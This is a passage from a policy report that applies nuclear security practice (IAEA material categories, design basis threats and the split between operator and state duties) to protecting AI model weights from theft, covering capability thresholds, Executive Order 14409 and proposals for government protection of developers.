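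The IAEA's approach to sabotage may be a better precedent for protecting model weights than its table for theft. A site's theft category is a poor guide to the harm sabotage could do. Fresh highly enriched fuel is very attractive to thieves but would release little radiation if blown up, while the same fuel after use is harder to steal and more dangerous to disperse. For sabotage, the state therefore decides what level of harm is unacceptable, such as a certain radiation dose at the site boundary, and the operator works out which targets could cause that harm if sabotaged.

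The IAEA also offers a cruder method for reactors, which uses thermal power as a proxy for the amount of radioactive material that could escape. Reactors above 100 megawatts go into the highest of three groups, and those of 2 megawatts or less into the lowest. AI regulators have a similar choice between measuring the harm a model could do and using a simpler proxy, such as the size of its training run.

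### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, which leaves time to prepare a secure facility. An auditor can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran, without access to the weights. Measuring compute also doesn't require agreement on which answers about viruses are dangerous.

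Compute is a less stable guide to danger than a reactor's power. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that first took 10^26 operations would take only about 10^25 two years later, so a threshold of 10^26 would cover the original model but miss later models with the same ability. Distillation also reduces the compute needed, since an imitator starts from another model's answers. Meanwhile, an old model above the threshold would stay under strict protection even after better ones were free to download.

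Compute also doesn't measure what a model was trained on. A modest model trained mostly on biological data could be more useful for making a pathogen than a much larger one trained to write advertisements. And if the rules became much stricter at 10^26 operations, some developers would plan runs of 9.9 × 10^25, much as reactor designers settled on 19.75% enrichment.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

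The alternative is to test what a model can do and set its security according to the result. Major AI developers publish safety frameworks along these lines. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, wrote a template for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws on features common to such frameworks and on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR cautions that the template's measures may not be sufficient.

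In the August 2025 version, the tier for cyberattacks begins when a model could carry out damaging attacks on its own at no greater cost than human experts. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must reach the third of five security levels on RAND's scale, which means being able to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights.

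A thief can take a model as soon as it exists, perhaps weeks before anyone finishes testing it, so the developer has to predict what the model will be able to do. METR asks developers to estimate when they will reach each higher tier. In the November 2025 version, they also run quick tests during training each time "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles. The increase in compute prompts the developer to check the model's category but doesn't determine it.

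Capability tests come closest to measuring the harm a thief could do, but they are much less reliable than a weighing scale, partly because chance affects the results. If a developer tightens security when a model solves at least 20 of 40 eight-hour challenges, it has about a one-in-five chance of missing a model that would solve 55% of such challenges in the long run. Lowering the threshold to 16 reduces that chance to about one in fifty. This would be one way to set the safety margins in METR's template, though it would sometimes over-protect a weaker model.

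Poor testing is harder to correct for. A model may fail because the testers gave it bad instructions, too little time or the wrong software tools, and asking it more questions would repeat the mistake. The template therefore requires the best available methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The tests should also cover what a thief could do with the weights after removing the model's refusals, which may be much more than a customer could do. A developer that grades its own models also saves money if it finds them harmless, so a regulator would need a way to repeat the tests.

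A correct result can still go out of date as people find new uses for a model after its release, connect it to better tools or train it further on a narrow subject. METR asks the developer to retest the model after further training and before giving it new tools. It also asks for a full reassessment of the most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. A thief will not report his improvements, so the original grade should leave room for them.

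METR's template also drops the requirement for robust security if the model is inferior to one that anyone can download. This comparison should cover each dangerous ability separately, because open models seem to be further behind in cyber capabilities than on average.

### Economic value

A company could instead protect each model according to its commercial value, which reflects how attractive the weights are to many thieves, especially rival companies and the states that support them. This rule would also protect a valuable model with no known dangerous use. Companies know roughly what their models cost and earn, so they could apply the rule without specialised testing.

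But commercial value is a poor measure of harm to the public. A customer-service model might earn billions but give a criminal nothing he could not already download, and a research model for designing toxins might be dangerous without earning anything. Commercial value can also change within weeks as prices and competitors change. Companies already have good reason to protect what earns them money. The main reason for governments to intervene is that companies might spend too little on preventing harm to everyone else.

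The IAEA's No. 27-G covers only theft of nuclear material for a bomb and sabotage that releases radiation. States may also protect a plant because losing it would be costly or embarrassing, but the IAEA gives no guidance there on economic importance. An AI baseline could similarly leave owners to protect their own trade secrets.

### An illustrative table for model weights

Dangerous capability is probably the best variable for grading model weights, with compute as an early warning and downloadable models as a comparison. The table below is this report's own illustration of how the three could be combined. Its numbers are placeholders, and a real version would cover more kinds of harm.

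| Category | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Solves half the challenges that take an expert 80 hours | Could guide people without specialist training to a weapon that kills thousands | Inner area |
| II | Solves half the challenges that take an expert 8 hours | Gives trained specialists substantial help towards such a weapon | Protected area |
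| III | Falls short of Category II but is better than any downloadable model | Falls short of Category II but gives more help than any downloadable model | Limited access area |
| Below III | No better than a downloadable model | No more help than a downloadable model gives | Prudent management practice |

The more dangerous of the two abilities sets the category. To leave a margin for error, a developer would move a model up to a category when it reached half the stated task length, so Category I would in practice start at 40 hours. An untested model would take the category of the developer's strongest tested model, or the next category up if its training used more than four times that model's effective compute. A model would drop below Category III once downloadable models matched it in both columns.

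Suppose a company's best model solves half the 20-hour challenges and gives specialists some help with biology, which puts it in Category II. The company plans a new model with five times the effective compute, so it has to prepare Category I security before training starts. The finished model manages 60-hour challenges, which is below the 80 hours in the table but above the 40-hour trigger, so it stays in Category I. A year later, somebody releases an open-weight model that matches it in both columns of the table, and the company can relax its security. The company could also do so if a thief posted the original weights online.

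A small difference in measurement could not move a model near a threshold from Category I to Category III, as it could the uranium in the earlier example. The table would still go out of date as models improved, and if every frontier model ended up in Category I, it would no longer help set priorities. METR asks developers to always define at least one tier beyond what their models can currently do. An international baseline could also include such a tier, and keep the table's numbers in its lower-level guidance.

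The IAEA's rule about adding up has an AI counterpart for files that a thief could combine. A developer might take a downloadable model, train it further on hacking and store only the changes, in a file a hundredth the size of the model. That file is useless alone, but a thief can download the original model, so the file should have the same category as the finished model. Encrypted weights and their key are also worth much more together than apart. A company that keeps them on separate systems with separate staff could argue for protecting each less strictly, like the operator with two separately run buildings.

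Countries would also have to agree on how to test models, because two laboratories that use different challenges may put the same model in different categories, whereas two that weigh the same plutonium should get nearly the same answer. A shared set of challenges would help, but it would have to stay secret so that developers could not train their models on the answers.

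## Public requirements and a secret description of the threat

For its most dangerous sites, a state also writes a design basis threat, which describes the attackers the operator must be able to defeat. The operator needs this description as well as the category of its material, because a fence that keeps out a burglar may delay ten soldiers for no more than a minute.

In paragraphs 3.34 to 3.40 of No. 13, the IAEA recommends that the state define the threat from credible information, pay attention to insiders and keep the result under review. The state should use a design basis threat for the theft of Category I material and for sabotage that could have serious radiological consequences. A more general threat assessment can be enough for lesser targets. The IAEA explains the method in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*,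 a public guide from 2021 (No. 10-G, Rev. 1).

### Assessing who might attack

One authority leads the threat assessment, with help from intelligence services, police, armed forces, customs, computer security centres and the nuclear regulator. They collect intelligence about particular groups and reports of past incidents, including attacks on other kinds of infrastructure, since a group that has bombed a pipeline may be able to bomb a power station. Each agency should say how confident it is in the information it provides. The IAEA also wants officials to consider capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, because defences designed only for known threats might fail against later ones.

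The guide lists twenty characteristics to consider for each adversary, such as motive, persistence, willingness to die, group size, weapons, money, computer skills and knowledge of the site. Officials leave each operator to describe particular attacks later, when it works out how such people might attack its own site.

### Turning the assessment into a design basis threat

Suppose a country with a plutonium store has identified three adversaries. The first is a smuggling gang of twelve people with rifles. The second is a cell of four extremists who can use explosives and have a friend on the site's staff. The third is a group of protesters who climb fences.

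Officials first screen out adversaries who could not do serious harm, or who have neither the motive nor the intention to try. The protesters could not carry off plutonium, so officials can exclude them and record why. The gang has never shown interest in plutonium, but the IAEA advises caution about dismissing a capable group only because it seems to lack a motive.

Officials have to ignore existing defences when they judge what an adversary could do. If they left a gang out of the design basis threat because the store has a strong vault door, the design basis threat would give the operator no reason to keep the door.

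Next, officials sort the remaining adversaries into types and combine their characteristics. They should not simply take the worst feature of each, because the result could be a group that is unlikely to exist, perhaps twelve explosives experts with an inside helper, and the operator would spend money defending against it.

Officials then adjust the description for policy reasons. They might assume a gang of fifteen people instead of twelve because the intelligence is limited, or because they want the defences to remain adequate as the threat grows. They might also lower the number to save money. The IAEA lets a state weigh the cost of protection against the benefits of the facility and the harm an attack would do, and compare that cost with what society spends on protecting other dangerous things, such as explosives or biological agents. The IAEA expects that caution and most other policy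 factors will increase the capabilities officials assume, and that cost–benefit considerations will sometimes reduce them.

Officials also adapt the description to the site, for instance by adding boats if the plant is on a river. Finally, the lead authority takes comments from other agencies and affected parties, including operators, and decides what the description will contain. The authority leaves out attackers too strong for an operator to handle, who are mainly the state's responsibility.

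### A public form with secret answers

The guide includes a model design basis threat, a blank form with one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed attackers. The entries are instructions such as "Insert a number" or "Insert yes or no". Officials fill in how many attackers to expect, whether they are willing to die, what explosives they have and whether an insider helps them actively or only passes on information. For computer attacks, officials record whether the attackers write their own software tools, can tamper with the supply chain, can keep attacking over a long period and have help from someone such as a system administrator.

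The IAEA advises states to protect a completed form as sensitive information. If thieves learned that a plant's guards had prepared for eight attackers, they could bring twelve.

Even the operator does not always see the secret description of the threat. If the regulator sets a result to achieve, it gives the operator the design basis threat. If the regulator prescribes specific measures, it can work from a simpler document, called a representative threat statement, and pass on only the measures. The first approach lets the operator fit its defences to its own site but requires more expertise on both sides. Under that approach, an AI company would need staff whom the government trusts with the secret description, and a small company may not have any.

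The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat description every 12 to 18 months, and again whenever an attack or a change of policy makes it outdated. Between reviews, the state can use threat levels agreed with operators in advance, each with its own extra precautions. An AI regulator would probably depend heavily on these levels, since a new model can give attackers better hacking tools within weeks.

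### How the United States divides public from secret

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979, according to its answers to common questions. The current text is 10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. It describes two threats, one of sabotage, mainly of power reactors, and one of theft of the nuclear material most useful for bombs. The two descriptions are almost identical.

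In both, the attackers are well trained, dedicated and "willing to kill or be killed". They may attack in one or more groups, through one or more entry points. They have hand-held automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for land and water. Knowledgeable insiders may give them information or join the attack. The operator also has to prepare for an internal threat, bombs in land vehicles and boats, and a cyber attack.

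The regulation does not give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced most of the regulation's wording, says that the NRC puts details such as specific weapons and ammunition into separate "adversary characteristics documents". Only people with clearance and a need to know can read them. The NRC can revise these documents without changing the regulation, as long as the new details fit its wording.

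The public wording therefore limits what the secret documents can contain, and the NRC loosened some of those limits in 2007. The old text described the attackers' weapons as "up to and including" a certain kind, and the NRC cut this to "including" to allow more flexibility in the range of weapons. It also deleted "four-wheel drive" from the description of the attackers' vehicles. This made the regulation less likely to go out of date but less informative.

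The regulation describes an armed assault in a long list and a computer attack only with the words "A cyber attack". That may be enough for plutonium, but a threat description for model weights would need to give most of its detail on computer attacks.

### The changes after September 2001

The NRC issued new threat requirements by order on April 29, 2003, more than nineteen months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It had ordered other security measures in the meantime. The 2003 orders required operators to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the plant and screen employees more thoroughly.

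In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitioned the NRC to extend the design basis threat to cover the capabilities the September 11 attackers had shown, with a safety margin. It also wanted plants to build shields, which it called "beamhenges", that could withstand a jumbo jet. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required the NRC to revise the threat by regulation and consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and threats from the air.

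The final rule came out in March 2007, five and a half years after the attacks. The NRC added suicidal attackers, multiple groups and entry points, waterborne bombs and computer attacks, but not attacks from the air. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* describes the rule as covering attacks from land, water and the internet. When it proposed the rule, the NRC considered stronger airport and airline security the best protection against an airborne attack. In 2009 it required reactors to have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

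Several commenters on the draft objected that plants would not have to defend against nineteen attackers, the number who took part on September 11. The NRC replied that one US government report had described the attacks as four separate hijackings. It acknowledged that the FBI had treated them as a single act by four coordinated teams, and said these conflicting views were only one part of a larger statistical analysis of how many attackers to plan for. Because both the analysis and the number were secret, the critics could not check this reply.

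Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, two campaign groups, challenged the rule in court in May 2007. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2009.

### Whether cost decided the threat

Critics also charged that the NRC had chosen a threat that operators could afford to meet. The best-known version of this criticism came in a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that the NRC's process was generally logical and had produced a more demanding threat. However, they also found that the NRC's threat staff had changed some of their recommendations after the nuclear industry objected to including certain weapons. This made it appear that the staff had considered what the industry found feasible to defend against instead of what terrorists could do.

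NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. In the 2007 notice, the NRC described the threat as the set of adversary features against which "private security forces should reasonably have to defend". Some such limit is unavoidable, because private guards cannot have all the weapons of an army. But "reasonably" could refer to the law, to the proper role of the state or to the operator's budget, and the public text does not specify which.

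The auditors did not prove that cost had lowered the described threat, and the officials' explanation may be correct, but outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart. Operators also have a legitimate role in the process. The IAEA advises states to consider operators' views on the financial, operational and safety effects of a proposed threat, as well as what they know about threats to their own sites.

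One remedy is to keep the intelligence judgement separate from the decision about cost. The auditors recommended that an office other than the threat staff collect the industry's comments. A state could also record every change it makes to the threat description because of cost, so that a legislator or inspector with clearance can see how much the final version differs from the original assessment. These safeguards would matter at least as much in AI, where a few companies know far more than most regulators do about their own networks and the attacks on them.

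### NTI's minimum threat for every state

Each state decides which attackers to include in its design basis threat, so a government that wants to save money can include only weak ones and still follow the recommended process.

In its 2026 paper on the revision of INFCIRC/225, NTI proposes a floor. It wants the IAEA's Implementing Guides to emphasise that every nuclear power plant and all Category I material should have protection against at least:

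- a well-placed insider
- a modest group of well-trained, well-armed outsiders who can operate as more than one team
- insiders and outsiders working together
- evolving threats, such as computer attacks and drones
- plausible capabilities and tactics that nobody has yet demonstrated.

NTI also wants the main recommendations to include continuous threat analysis, prompt warnings to operators and checks on how operators respond. It proposes that each state's design basis threat include any tactics attackers have used in that country or nearby. The IAEA's 2021 guide already covers regular reviews and sharing threat information, so this part of the proposal would mostly give existing advice more weight.

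The minimum threat would have less authority, because NTI would put it in the lower tier. Case Lackner's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (NTI, 2025) notes that states generally see INFCIRC/225 as more authoritative than the other publications in the Series.

The floor would let outsiders, who cannot see a state's design basis threat, ask its government the more precise question of whether that threat includes an insider working with an armed team. The answer would be hard to interpret, because NTI does not say how many people make up a "modest group".

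An AI baseline could use the same approach with different attackers. It might require every company holding Category I weights to withstand a skilled group that has months to work, an employee with access to the weights, and the two acting together. It might also require each company to plan for tampering with hardware or software before delivery, and for hacking tools at least as good as its own best model could provide. The last requirement would raise the baseline automatically as models improved.

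### Executive Order 14409

The United States has started to build a secret process for AI, but it concerns the models and not the attackers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gives several departments 60 days to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The departments must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

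The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The government shares its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

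The text of the order, the officials responsible and the deadlines are public. The tests are classified, and the order does not require the government to publish the threshold. The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 9, 2026) listed August 1 as the deadline for both the framework and the definition of a covered frontier model, which the order itself does not provide. It noted that the order also leaves unclear who should do some of the technical work, and with what resources. It warned that the voluntary scheme could miss important models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems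 could make those systems a target.

Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies may wonder how voluntary the framework will be in practice.

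### Which part to keep secret

A nuclear operator can look up the category of its material in a public table, but the details of the attacker it must defend against are secret. Under the American executive order on AI, a classified process sets the line between ordinary and dangerous models, and there is no description of an attacker at all.

| | US nuclear rules | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
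| Which items are sensitive | Public categories based on type, mass and enrichment | Threshold set through classified tests |
| Who might attack | Public outline, secret details | No description |
| Who decides | The NRC, after public comment on the outline | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| What the operator or developer does | Shows that it can defeat the attacker | May give the government early access |
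| Legal force | Condition of a licence | Voluntary |

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Publishing them would let developers train on the questions and might teach attackers something about breaking into computers. The government may also not want to reveal which hacking techniques it considers most dangerous.

These reasons are weaker for the threshold itself. The government could announce that a model qualifies if it solves half of the challenges that take an expert eight hours, without releasing any of the challenges. An earlier order, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in 2025, set a public threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute for reporting to the government, so developers could tell in advance which models it covered.

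Keeping the threshold secret may not stop developers from aiming just below it. A developer that submits several models and learns which ones qualified can estimate the threshold. Foreign governments and the public have more reason to want the threshold enforced, but they lack this information. Secrecy would also make it hard for a smaller developer to decide how much security to build before training its first powerful model.

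An international baseline would work better if it followed the nuclear arrangement. The capability categories would be public so that governments could agree on which models need the strongest protection, but the test questions would be secret. Each state would then write its own description of the attackers, publish the outline and show the details only to its own companies. The public outline might include a well-funded group that can find unknown software flaws, bribe an employee and tamper with a supplier's equipment. The secret part would specify how many employees the group could bribe, what access those employees have and which techniques the state's intelligence agencies have already seen.

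## Attacks beyond what an operator must defeat, and the state's part

The design basis threat also limits the operator's duty. In its 2021 guide, the IAEA asks each state to decide how strong an attacker must be before the state takes over the main responsibility, and to keep the design basis threat below that level. The state weighs the cost and the disruption to the plant when it chooses the level. Operators may still have to help against stronger attackers and limit the damage they do.

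The guards at the plutonium store in the previous section prepare for a gang of fifteen. If forty people attacked with mortars, the guards would be expected only to raise the alarm and delay them until the army arrived. If the walls and guards can hold for thirty minutes and the nearest soldiers need fifty, the state has to station soldiers closer or get the operator to build thicker walls. The state can also prevent attacks in ways that no operator can. Its intelligence service can infiltrate the group, its police can arrest members, and its diplomats can press a neighbouring government to stop sheltering them.

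### Why American plants need not prepare for enemy attack

The United States put part of this line into its regulations with 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). Under the rule, a company applying to build and run a reactor does not have to provide design features or other measures specifically against attacks or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adopted the rule during a dispute about Cuba.

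In 1967, Florida Power & Light wanted to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, thought the Atomic Energy Commission should consider whether Cuba might bomb them. He was worried mainly about the years from 1970 to 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running. The Commission's hearing board refused to let him question witnesses on the subject, and the Commission then made excluding it a general rule. Siegel, representing himself, challenged both decisions in court and lost in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (D.C. Cir. 1968).

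The Commission had argued that a civilian company cannot predict how an enemy will attack, or build a reactor that withstands every modern weapon. It said the country relies on its armed forces for that protection, and all citizens share the burden. Much of the relevant information was also secret, and the Commission did not want to discuss the rest at public hearings. The judges accepted its view that requiring companies to protect reactors against enemy attack would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear energy. They added that Congress did expect an applicant to prove its plant secure against its own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity".

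### A blurred boundary

The 1967 exemption is for attacks by an enemy of the state, whereas the design basis threat is defined by what attackers can do. When the NRC revised the threat in 2007, industry groups argued that toughening it further would conflict with the exemption. Other commenters asked why al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy of the state. The NRC replied that the exemption was mainly about attacks that only foreign armed forces could typically carry out. An attack could therefore exceed the design basis threat without coming from an enemy of the state. The NRC could also toughen the threat later without breaching the exemption, for example if private guards gained better equipment.

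Commenters also wanted the NRC to define exactly where the company's duties end and the government's begin. The NRC thought this "neither possible nor desirable" and preferred joint planning with police and other agencies. It expected guards to keep fighting a force stronger than the one they were required to defeat, though with gradually declining effect.

Some commenters concluded that the government should guard the plants itself. The NRC had no power to order this and opposed the idea. It argued that federal guards or soldiers would confuse the chain of command and create two classes of employee at a plant, both responsible for reactor safety during an attack.

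Public Citizen challenged the 2007 rule in court, arguing that the threat should not depend on what private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat. The challenge failed, and according to Courthouse News, the judges held that "adequate protection" does not mean "absolute protection".

If the boundary between the operator's and the state's responsibilities is blurred, some attacks may be too strong for the guards and too sudden for the army. The Congressional Research Service reported critics' claims that the design basis threat left out weapons that terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades. It also cited news reports that an NRC staff proposal to increase the attackers' assumed capabilities failed in January 2009 because the commissioners split 2–2. The government should prepare for any weapon that guards do not have to, but the public cannot check whether it does.

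### The occupation of Zaporizhzhya

The Zaporizhzhya plant in southern Ukraine has six reactors and is the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Russian troops captured it on March 4, 2022, after fighting that set a training building on fire. Ukrainian staff kept running the reactors under Russian armed guard. That autumn, Russian forces detained the plant's Ukrainian director for several days, and President Putin decreed that a Russian state company would take over the plant. Ukraine still regards the plant as its own.

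The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection offer little guidance for a case like Zaporizhzhya, because they assume a state that controls the site and wants to protect it. At Zaporizhzhya the attacker became the guard force, put pressure on the staff and brought in its own regulator. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material also leaves the conduct of armed forces in war to the law of war.

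Two days before the capture, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, set out seven "pillars" of nuclear safety and security that both sides should preserve:

- the physical integrity of reactors, fuel ponds and waste stores
- safety and security equipment that works at all times
- staff who can do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure
- a secure power supply from the grid
- uninterrupted supplies and transport to and from the site
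- radiation monitoring and emergency preparedness
- reliable communication with the regulator and others.

Most of this was ordinary IAEA advice applied to a war. The pillars describe what a plant needs but do not make anyone responsible for defending it. In September 2022 Grossi led a team of inspectors and other experts across the front line to Zaporizhzhya, and the IAEA kept staff there afterward. In May 2023 he gave the UN Security Council five further principles for the plant, including that nobody should attack it, launch attacks from it, or use it as a base for heavy weapons.

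The IAEA's presence gave other countries an independent account of events at the plant. Its staff reported mines near the perimeter in 2023 and drone strikes on the site in 2024. In September 2025 the plant lost all outside power for the tenth time in the war and ran on diesel generators for about a month. The reactors had been shut down for years by then, but their fuel still needed cooling. The IAEA could report these dangers and negotiate local ceasefires for repairs, but it could not make the army leave.

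In its 2026 paper, NTI acknowledges that risks from states lie outside the IAEA's traditional territory, but argues that nuclear security can no longer concentrate only on terrorists, because governments may deliberately target plants and put their staff under extreme stress for long periods. NTI proposes more modest wording for INFCIRC/225, under which states and operators would plan for long disruptions to staffing, supplies, outside power and inspections. This proposal draws mainly on the COVID-19 pandemic. Such plans could make a plant safer during an occupation, but they would not prevent one.

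### The ordinary thief of weights

An attack by a foreign government is an exceptional case in nuclear security, but it is the most feared threat to model weights. In the War on the Rocks article *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that Chinese intelligence services are very likely already targeting American AI companies. He cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every twelve hours. Those cases cover all kinds of technology, so they are evidence of how active the spies are, but not of how many have reached model weights. Still, an AI baseline that copied 10 CFR 50.13 would excuse companies from defending against the attackers they most need to stop.

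The reasons for the nuclear exemption apply only partly to AI companies. No AI company has the budget of a large intelligence service, and much of what governments know about such services is secret. But Turkey Point could rely on the US armed forces because bombing it would have started a war. Governments rarely go to war over spying, which can continue for years in peacetime without the victim noticing. The threat of military retaliation therefore protects weights much less than it protects a reactor.

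Guards can see whether they face a burglar or a tank, but a company often cannot tell who is attacking it, because a stolen password looks much the same whether a criminal or a spy is using it. An AI baseline should therefore follow the NRC's later approach and divide responsibility by the capability an attack requires. Companies would have to stop attacks that use stolen passwords, known software flaws or a bribed employee, even if a foreign government was behind them. The state would take the main responsibility for attacks that only a few governments can mount, such as secretly altering chips at a foreign factory.

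Because stolen weights can rarely be recovered, most of the state's help has to come before the attack, as warnings, vetting and better-protected buildings.

### Leaving companies to defend themselves

Arnold describes the case for light regulation, though he disagrees with it. Its supporters think AI companies already have good reason to protect their models, because none of them wants China to dominate the field. They also expect the United States to stay ahead by innovating faster while export controls slow Chinese developers. This approach costs taxpayers almost nothing and keeps government agencies out of private networks.

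A company bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $50 billion in damage from cyberattacks. Suppose also that better defences would cost $500 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. They would save the company an average of $100 million a year, so it would rationally refuse to pay for them. They would save society as a whole an average of $2.6 billion a year, more than five times their cost.

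Regulation could make the company spend the money, but the company cannot buy everything it needs. It cannot search intelligence files for a job applicant's foreign contacts or tap a hacking group's communications. Arnold also cites a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a company with unusual access to the industry, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. The report also found that Chinese-made parts could give spies a way in, and that companies often had no other supplier. A single buyer has little power to change a worldwide supply chain.

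### Government protection for private companies

Arnold would sort models into three tiers. Developers of low-risk models would have to disclose very little. In the middle tier, the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive items such as weights, and developers would have to evaluate their models for safety. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, federal vetting of staff and a new classification system that makes the models and the methods of building them state secrets. He compares their developers to private nuclear facilities, although American nuclear plants do not have to prepare for the foreign attackers he has in mind.

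*After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a lighter version. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, would help AI developers and data centres detect threats if they wanted it. Other agencies would speed up work on standards for high-security data centres and on tamper-resistant hardware. Intelligence agencies would pass on warnings at suitable levels of secrecy. This would help with attacks that a company could stop if it knew about them. For example, if an agency learned that a foreign service was altering a certain network switch, it could tell the company which models to replace.

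Nobody seems to know what full protection would cost. Arnold gives no estimate but describes the spending as a joint investment by government and industry. Rosen and Covino want a small pilot to test the feasibility and cost of secure inference, or running a finished model under advanced security measures. They also ask for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but that would mainly pay for testing and standards. If the Atomic Energy Commission was right that the whole country should share the burden of enemy attack, taxpayers should pay at least part of the cost of hardened sites.

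Companies may spend less of their own money on security if they expect the state to rescue them. A baseline could reduce this problem by requiring a company to meet its own duties before it qualifies for help. Foreign customers may also distrust a company whose network an American intelligence agency monitors. The NRC's worry about divided command applies here, because government security officers and company engineers might disagree about whether to disconnect a system that customers are using. Classifying training methods would also make it harder for outside researchers to find safety problems.

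### Keeping the most capable models in state facilities

Arnold doubts that a full programme like the Manhattan Project is necessary, but some AI companies already work with the US national laboratories that look after nuclear weapons. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratories use these models for research, and the companies keep their own copies elsewhere. A stricter system would keep the only copies of the most dangerous models on state premises.

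NTI similarly argues that states should keep nuclear material at as few sites as possible, because they can then get better security at lower cost. A state laboratory already has guards, staff with security clearance and networks with no connection to the internet. A model kept entirely inside such a network would be much harder to copy remotely.

A model held under this arrangement would also be much harder to sell. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips than a laboratory needs for its own research, and requires a connection to the outside world. If a model would have earned $10 billion a year, holding it back for six months would cost about $5 billion in revenue, on top of what the state spends on security. The arrangement makes most sense for models that a developer considers too dangerous to sell. Rosen and Covino give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company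 judged too dangerous to release publicly because of its cyber abilities.

CSIS also warns that if an AI company works closely with a weapons laboratory, a spy who only wants the company's model may appear to be probing nuclear systems. The government might then retaliate much more strongly than it would over ordinary commercial espionage. CSIS notes that this could also deter some thieves. But deterrence that relies on fear of a nuclear misunderstanding is dangerous for both countries. The laboratories' partnerships also give attackers more ways in, because each partner and cloud service that handles shared data may have weaker security.

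State facilities would also give the government exclusive control over very capable models, which it could use for surveillance or military purposes. Other governments would probably assume it was doing so and speed up their own programmes.

Government protection of private sites looks like the most practical international baseline for Category I models. Companies could defend lower categories themselves under ordinary regulation, and governments could hold the few models that nobody intends to sell. The baseline should require each state to name the agency that warns companies, say how quickly it must warn them, and decide who pays for defences against foreign intelligence services, but it need not choose an arrangement for every country. These requirements would avoid some of the vagueness of the American nuclear rules.

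### What rival states have in common

Nuclear states could agree on security guidance partly because none of them wanted terrorists to get a bomb. NTI points to the four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, where more than 50 world leaders recognised nuclear terrorism as one of the most challenging threats to international security, and more than 30 countries endorsed a commitment to set up programmes against insider threats. The main nuclear powers gave up little by cooperating, because they already had their own plutonium and did not need to steal each other's.

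Rival states want each other's model weights. If a government helps write a baseline that keeps its own spies out of foreign AI companies, it gives up a possible source of technology. But the baseline would also help protect its own country, since criminals who stole a model from a rival's company could use it against hospitals and banks anywhere. A terrorist group that used a stolen model to make a pathogen could start an epidemic that spread worldwide.

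A government might therefore want its rival's security to be good enough to stop criminals but not its own intelligence service. A realistic shared baseline might be a public agreement on defences against criminal gangs, terrorists and dishonest employees, with each government free to add stronger defences against foreign states in secret. Many basic measures work against both kinds of attacker, so the agreement would still make spying somewhat harder.

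A foreign intelligence service that steals a model creates another copy, perhaps one less secure than the company's. If criminals then steal that copy, both countries suffer. The country that was robbed would therefore want the thief to guard the model well, although neither government could easily say so.

Open-weight models weaken the shared interest. A government that lets its companies publish a model six months after a rival builds a similar one cannot be very worried about criminals having it. The shared interest would be strongest for abilities that no government wants published, such as substantial help in making biological weapons.

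### The US–China dialogue

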